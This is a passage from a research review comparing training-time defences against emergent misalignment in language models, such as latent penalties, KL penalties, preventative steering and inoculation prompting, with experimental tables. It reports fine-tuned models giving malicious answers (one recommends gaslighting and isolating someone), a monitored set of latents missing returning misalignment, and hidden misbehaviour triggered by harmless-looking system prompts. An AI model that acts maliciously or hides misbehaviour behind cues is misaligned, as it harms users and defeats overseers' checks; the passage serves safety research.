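Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four other methods: inoculation prompting, preventative steering, steering the finished model, and a penalty on changes to the model's output. BLOCK-EM gave the best trade-off between reducing misalignment and keeping the trained behaviour. They ran all the methods themselves, so the comparison may favour BLOCK-EM, their own method, which they probably knew best how to tune. They also compared the methods only on data that teach bad behaviour, so it's unclear how BLOCK-EM affects how well a model learns a harmless task.

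The output penalty is the most common baseline. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities *p* are from the original model's probabilities *p₀*:

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / p₀(w)],

summed over all possible next tokens *w*. Suppose the original model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.37. The cost is the same whether the favoured word is malicious or exactly what the developer wanted to teach. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's tests, the KL penalty weakened the trained behaviour more than BLOCK-EM did for a similar reduction in misalignment.

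An independent comparison, by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found the same weakness in the KL penalty. It didn't include BLOCK-EM, which no outside team appears to have tested yet. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. Besides methods that add the unwanted trait during training, they tested three other defences:

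- the KL penalty
- LDIFS, a penalty on the squared distance between the new and original activations at every fifth layer, in all directions
- adding 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models find them much harder to predict than the aligned model does

They also trained the model on algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings, to see whether each defence would stop it from learning something unusual but harmless. The first three columns below give shares of all answers, averaged over the four harmful datasets. The last column gives the range over the three versions with swapped operators.

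| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Correct, swapped algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30 to 38% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 29 to 38% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0 to 1% |
| Chosen harmless examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 33 to 38% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the broad misalignment, but it also halved the narrow behaviour and stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra. It didn't stop the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language it barely knew, where accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty seems to interfere with learning when the right answer contradicts what the original model would say.

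The harmless examples had the best results in this table, but their advantage was smaller in the 32-billion-weight version of the model. The average misalignment rate in that version was 30.3% without a defence, 4.5% with the examples and 2.8% with the KL penalty, though the examples preserved much more of the narrow behaviour than the penalty did. Most of these scores, including all those in the table, come from single training runs.

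LDIFS also left the narrow behaviour and the incoherence unchanged, so its penalty was probably too weak to restrict training. The result is therefore not strong evidence against penalising activations in general. Kaczér and colleagues tried strengths only up to 1. A stronger penalty might work, though it would also restrict harmless changes, since LDIFS doesn't single out any features.

A KL penalty may also limit unwanted changes when the training data are harmless. *Objective Matters* (2026) used several methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct solutions to school maths problems, and measured how far each model moved towards the "Dark Triad" traits of narcissism, machiavellianism and psychopathy. In the longer runs, the KL penalty was one of two methods that consistently produced smaller changes than the rest. The protection may not last if the model is then trained without the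 penalty. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that broad misalignment appeared after very little such training.

### Why misalignment returns under longer training

BLOCK-EM's results all come from one pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, it reached about 32% after two passes. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 latents had not become active again, and monitoring only those latents would not have revealed the misalignment.

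They considered three explanations.

- **The latents no longer mean the same thing.** Fine-tuning might have changed how the model represents information, so that the SAE no longer fits it. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.
- **The later layers recover the behaviour.** Layers 21 to 32 have no penalty and could learn to be malicious without the blocked latents. But misalignment returned even when these layers were frozen.
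- **The model uses other directions at layer 20 or earlier.** The 20 latents might cover only some of the directions that can cause misalignment.

A toy example shows how the third could happen. Suppose later layers produce malicious answers when the activation's projection onto (0.6, 0.8) is high, and the penalised latent measures only the activation's first number. Without a penalty, the smallest change that raises the projection by 2 is adding (1.2, 1.6). The penalty discourages this change because it increases the first number. Adding (0, 2.5) leaves the first number alone and still raises the projection by 2, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. This change is larger, so training may take longer to produce it.

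Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Ustaomeroglu and Qu took the model that had become misaligned despite the penalty and replaced its layer-20 activation with the original model's for every token it generated. Misalignment fell to zero, no answers were incoherent, and 2% were refusals. The changes in the later layers were therefore not enough to cause misalignment by themselves. The experiment doesn't show which directions were responsible, because it replaced the whole activation.

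In the second, they repeated the search for latents on the same model and found 20 new ones at layer 20 that could also induce and repair misalignment, though their effects were weaker. The new latents' average score, which adds the two effects together, was 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set.

Penalising latents from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout longer training, but the combined set had 100 latents and the original had 20. In the one-pass experiments, larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, and once Ustaomeroglu and Qu accounted for size, it made little difference which model the latents came from. To show that the new latents matter, and not just the size of the set, they would need to compare the combined set with 100 latents from the first search alone.

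Early stopping may be a simpler solution. It usually worked in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and kept over 90% of task performance. But the financial advice caused 40% misalignment within a single pass, so stopping after one pass would not have been enough without the penalty.

### A penalty on the refusal direction

The unwanted change can also move to other layers. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that became less safe after training on 10,000 harmless examples of step-by-step reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fulfilled 10.0% of harmful requests before the training and 20.3% after it, while the 7B version went from 13.3% to 25.3%.

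Zhu and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for refusing harmful requests at each layer. They then added

γ · (1/|M|) Σ [(h − h⁰) · v]²

to the loss, where *M* is the set of penalised layers, *v* the direction at each layer, and *h* and *h⁰* the new and original activations. The number γ sets the strength. Unlike BLOCK-EM's penalty, this one has the same cost in both directions, so it also discourages the model from becoming more inclined to refuse.

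In the 7B model, penalising layers 15 to 19 lowered the harmful rate to 11.3%. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 removed nearly all the movement in those layers, but later layers moved as much as they did without the penalty, and safety did not recover. The harmful rate returned to 10.0% only when Zhu and colleagues penalised layers 19 to 32.

It is less clear whether the models kept what the training taught them. Reasoning training had barely improved their test scores, so the penalty had little improvement to undo. On a test of graduate-level science, both models did slightly worse with the penalty than before any fine-tuning. The penalty also made the 7B model use extended reasoning less often, and harmful answers had mostly occurred when the models reasoned at length. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from undoing the reasoning that the training was meant to teach.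 Zhu and colleagues did not compare their method with other defences, and the original problem appeared in only two of the model sizes and families they tested.

BLOCK-EM and this penalty have both been tested only with LoRA, so it is hard to predict how they would work with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt's full fine-tuning on insecure code moved activations slightly away from the persona direction, so a one-sided penalty on movement towards it would have penalised almost nothing. That would have been harmless, since the insecure code caused hardly any misalignment in that experiment. Bad medical advice would be a harder test, because it did cause misalignment under full fine-tuning.

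## Training experiments that add a direction

Preventative steering does the opposite of ablation: it adds an unwanted trait to the model during fine-tuning. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 along with persona vectors. As Grant and colleagues restate the method, the activation *h* at one layer becomes

h′ = h + εv

at every token, where *v* is the vector for the unwanted trait and ε is the steering strength. The developer stops adding the vector once training ends.

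### Why supplying a trait can keep a model from learning it

Suppose a single number measures how malicious the model is, and the training answers are easiest to predict at a level of 5. If *a* is the level that the model's own weights produce and *s* is the amount that steering adds, a simple loss with this property is

L = ½(a + s − 5)².

Gradient descent changes *a* in proportion to 5 − *a* − *s* and stops when *a* + *s* = 5. The developer then turns off the steering, which leaves the model at *a* = 5 − *s*.

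| Model's own level at the start | Added by steering | Model's own level after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

Adding 4 to a model that starts at 1 leaves the weights nothing to learn. Adding 6 makes the total too high, so training pushes the model's own level below 1. The last row shows a model that was already malicious and becomes less so when trained under steering.

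Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through text. Two teams, led by Daniel Tan and Nevan Wichers, proposed it in 2025. The developer adds a prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removes it after training. If the prompt already makes malicious answers more likely, fitting those answers requires less change to the model's weights. Betley and colleagues' dataset of insecure code for a security course works similarly because each request includes a reason for the code to be insecure.

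### How well the two methods prevent malice

Grant and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuning it with LoRA on 4,681 malicious answers to ordinary questions. For a question about how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, the moderately malicious answer suggests exploiting the person's emotional vulnerabilities, and the strongly malicious one recommends gaslighting and isolating them. For steering, they added the "evil" persona vector at layer 20 with a strength of 2 during training. For inoculation, they put one of three malicious instructions, chosen at random, before each training example. The table gives the average malice score on a scale of 0 to 100, measured without the vector or the instructions.

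| Defence during training | Moderately malicious data | Strongly malicious data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 91.7 |
| Preventative steering | 1.3 | 33.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 2.0 | 31.6 |

On the strongly malicious data, scores for individual answers varied widely around the averages. About a third of each defended model's answers still scored 50 or more, so these models were often openly malicious.

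The content of the vector or prompt matters. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the malice that training without a defence produced, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. Neutral instructions and random sentences had almost as little effect. With prompts asking for sycophancy, malice scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the wording.

The methods differ most when the model is already malicious. Grant and colleagues took the model that scored 91.7 and trained it again on the same data. Steering lowered its score by 61.0 points compared with training without a defence, while the three prompts lowered it by only 0.7. At each steering strength they tried on both models, steering removed as much malice from this model as it prevented in the original one, to within 2.8 points. The toy model predicts this pattern because its final level, 5 − s, doesn't depend on the starting level.

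A single fixed prompt worked a little better than three varying ones. It lowered a moderately malicious model's score of 34.3 by an average of 8.7 points, but steering lowered the same model's score to 2.1.

The near tie on malice in Qwen2.5-7B doesn't extend to every model and trait. In Llama-3.1-8B, the malice score was 0.9 with prompting and 55.8 with steering. Steering also did little to stop Qwen2.5-7B from learning to hallucinate, with a score of 86.0 compared with 99.3 without a defence. Other teams' comparisons don't settle which method is better either. BLOCK-EM did better than both prompting and steering in its own developers' tests. Prompting and steering both did better than concept ablation in the nine setups of Riché and colleagues, but in the setups on emergent misalignment, the result for each of the two was the best of three attempts with different prompts or vectors.

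### What else the model fails to learn

Grant and colleagues also rewrote the strongly malicious answers in capital letters, so that the same data taught a harmful trait and a harmless habit. A selective defence would block only the malice. For their main experiments, they chose settings that let the model learn about half of the habit, so the loss of the other half is partly by design. Results at other settings show whether a better choice was available.

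| Defence during training | Malice score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Ten prompts in rotation | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Three prompts in rotation | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| One fixed prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Steering at a strength of 2 and rotating three prompts each removed about 65% of the malice, but they also removed 41% and 49% of the capitals, respectively. The settings that removed nearly all the malice also removed most of the capitals. A fixed prompt that asked only for capitals also cut the malice to 18% of its undefended level, so the loss isn't specific to malicious prompts. The model seems to have associated everything it learned with the prompt, including the trait that the prompt didn't mention. The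 effect depends on the training settings. With Tan and colleagues' settings, the malicious prompt preserved 39% of the capitals, and the prompt about capitals preserved 79% of the malice.

Drake and Eberstadt found a similar drawback with insecure code. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA and presented the code as a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero, but the share of the model's coherent code that was insecure also fell, from 27.8% to 9.7%. Although less insecure code would be welcome in practice, the drop means that inoculation suppressed much of the narrow behavior in the training data as well as the broader misalignment.

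Steering interferes less with a useful lesson when that lesson has little to do with the trait. In *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events that happened after its original training. They expected that learning to state unfamiliar facts might also make the model more likely to make things up, and it did. They then used a hallucination vector in two ways, each at the strength that returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20.

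| Training | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% |
| Steering towards hallucination during fine-tuning | 79% |
| Steering away from hallucination after fine-tuning | 37% |

Preventative steering therefore kept most of the new knowledge. It also did not change accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, whereas steering the finished model lowered it.

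The same researchers tried preventative steering on correct medical answers and on answers the model had written itself, neither of which teaches a bad trait. Malice stayed near zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero. MMLU accuracy hardly changed. The toy model predicts these drops because steering adds a trait that isn't needed to fit the data, and training then pushes the model's own level of that trait down. A developer who steers as a precaution will therefore change the model even when the data are clean. Besides becoming less sycophantic, the model may have become colder or too reluctant to agree, which MMLU can't detect because it tests factual knowledge.

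### How steering changes the training signal

Grant and colleagues tested the explanation behind the toy model by measuring the gradient at layer 20. Their measure is

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v),

averaged over tokens. It is positive when training pushes the activations towards the trait and negative when it pushes them away. On the strongly malicious data, *C* was 0.0122 without a defence and −0.0214 with steering, so steering reversed the push. The inoculation prompts reduced it to 0.0023, close to zero.

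Adding any vector makes training shift the model in the opposite direction, and this happened with a random vector too. But the data had not been moving the model along the random direction, so there was nothing useful to reverse.

The push also determines how steering affects the loss. Since steering adds εv at every token,

dL/dε = Σ (∂L/∂h) · v,

summed over the tokens. The loss therefore stops falling and starts to rise at the strength where the total push changes sign. In the toy model this happens at s = 4, and in Qwen2.5-7B it happened at a strength of about 0.75. At a strength of 2, steering made the malicious answers *harder* to predict, with an average loss of 3.97 per token instead of 3.70. The inoculation prompts made them easier to predict, at 3.36. It is therefore common but only partly right to say that both methods "explain away" the malice in the data. Prompting does seem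 to work that way, while steering at useful strengths goes past that point and makes training correct for the excess.

The toy model wrongly predicts that the language model learns no malice at the strength where the loss is lowest. At a strength of 1, slightly above that point, the malice score still reached 63.3. The language model must also be learning malice from the data in ways that don't depend on this direction at this layer.

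Further experiments confirm this. Grant and colleagues trained the model for one pass without steering, but at every layer they changed the gradient's component along the malice direction.

| Gradient along the malice direction | Malice after malicious data | Malice after harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Forced to push away from malice | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Forced to push towards malice | 96.1 | 97.7 |
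| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |

The same changes along a random direction had no effect, so the sign of this component can determine whether the model becomes malicious. But the model can also learn malice without this component, since removing it made almost no difference. Removing it during preventative steering raised the malice score from 23.6 to 43.2, still well below 90, so reversing the push accounts for only part of the protection. Inoculation prompting worked equally well without this component, with scores of 1.2 and 1.1.

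These interventions were also much cruder than either defence. Forcing the push towards malice lowered coherence from 89.4 to 31.0, and forcing it in either direction for more than one pass made the text incoherent.

The measurement may still help a developer choose a vector before training. It correctly indicated that the malice vector would reduce sycophancy but the sycophancy vector would not reduce malice. In Qwen3-4B, the push towards hallucination was already negative without a defence, and steering failed, leaving a score of 98.5. But strongly reversing the push doesn't guarantee success, because steering also reversed it in the hallucination experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and barely helped.

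Nadaf tested inoculation at the first training step. A framing that made the bad behaviour unsurprising reduced how strongly that step favoured misaligned answers. A scrambled text of the same length had about a tenth of the effect, so the meaning of the framing mattered. The reduction was slightly larger than the small gap between insecure code and its teaching version. Nadaf didn't train a model to the end with this framing, so the result supports the proposed mechanism but can't show how much misalignment inoculation prevents.

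### Steering away from the trait

If adding malice during training can make a model less malicious, subtracting it should have the opposite effect. In the toy model, steering by −4 lowers the total from 1 to −3. Training then has to raise the model's own level to 9 to fit the data. When the steering stops, the model is more malicious than ordinary training would have made it.

Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering it away from a persona direction, using three random seeds. On average, 49.7% of all answers were misaligned, compared with 24.2% without steering, and the increase was at least 23 percentage points in every run. Steering with random directions of the same length gave rates of 15.5 to 19.4%, so a general disturbance to the activations can't explain the increase. Steering away from the persona direction at half the strength, tested with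 one seed, gave a rate of 37.8%.

Drake and Eberstadt take this as a warning against removing the direction when the training data are openly harmful, but ablation works differently from steering away. In the toy model, steering away subtracts a fixed amount, which the model can cancel by becoming more malicious. Ablation keeps the total at 0 whatever the model's own level is, so the gradient for *a* is zero and *a* stays at 1. Nadaf's ablation during training on risky financial advice, which is also openly harmful, left no misaligned answers.

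The two experiments used different model sizes, datasets and training methods, so they don't show how ablation would work on the medical data. They still show that subtracting a direction during training can have a very different effect from adding it, and a developer who subtracts malice because that seems safer could double the misalignment.

### Traits that return with a cue

A defended model may have learned to misbehave only under conditions that resemble its training. In the toy example, the model that ends at 1 still reaches 5 if someone adds 4 again. Chat users can't add a vector to the model's activations, but they might write a prompt that recreates those conditions.

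Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this for inoculation prompting. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while instructing it to be a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as an instruction to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

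The cue can even contradict the inoculation prompt. In another experiment, a few of the training answers matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, while most of the inoculated models almost never did. With the training prompt, those inoculated models nearly always did. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many cases. With a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower set of cues brought it back, all close to that prompt's wording, so the problem varies a lot with the choice of prompt.

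GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version of insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

The same problem can occur without inoculation. They also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the share rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python strings. Mixing in harmless examples, which worked well as a defence in Kaczér and colleagues' tests, may therefore leave misbehaviour that ordinary questions don't reveal.

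Training a model on its own answers reduced the effect, and so did including written reasoning in the training answers. In an experiment with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave 21.6% misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. After training on its own answers, similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered any misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the prompt was 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same answers. These results may help explain why inoculation has worked better in Anthropic's own training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a report that it reduced emergent misalignment there by 75 to 90%, in a setup where models learn from their own answers and reason before giving them. But those tests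 left out the training prompt, so they may have missed some cues that trigger misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test preventative steering, so the closest evidence comes from Grant and colleagues. Every example in their training data began with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they replaced it after training with Qwen's default system prompt, the steered model's malice score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, and the inoculated model's from 31.6 to 1.2. The undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. Most of the malice that remained under either defence therefore depended on the training prompt, which is unrelated to malice. Testing the steered model only with the default prompt would have made the defence look almost perfect.

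Other results suggest that steering does more than make the trait appear only when a cue is present. A random vector did not protect the model, as it would have if any distinctive signal were enough. After training, the steered model's activations also projected 7.0 lower onto the malice direction than the original model's, while the inoculated model's projected 2.2 higher and the undefended model's 5.7 higher. Grant and colleagues took these measurements without the vector, so steering had moved the model itself away from the trait along this direction, though a prompt might still move it back.

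Activations may help find such prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour if they put the model in a hidden state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing the prompts' text alone. For a model trained with preventative steering, a tester could look for prompts that raise the projection onto the steering vector, which the developer already has, and check whether the malice returns.
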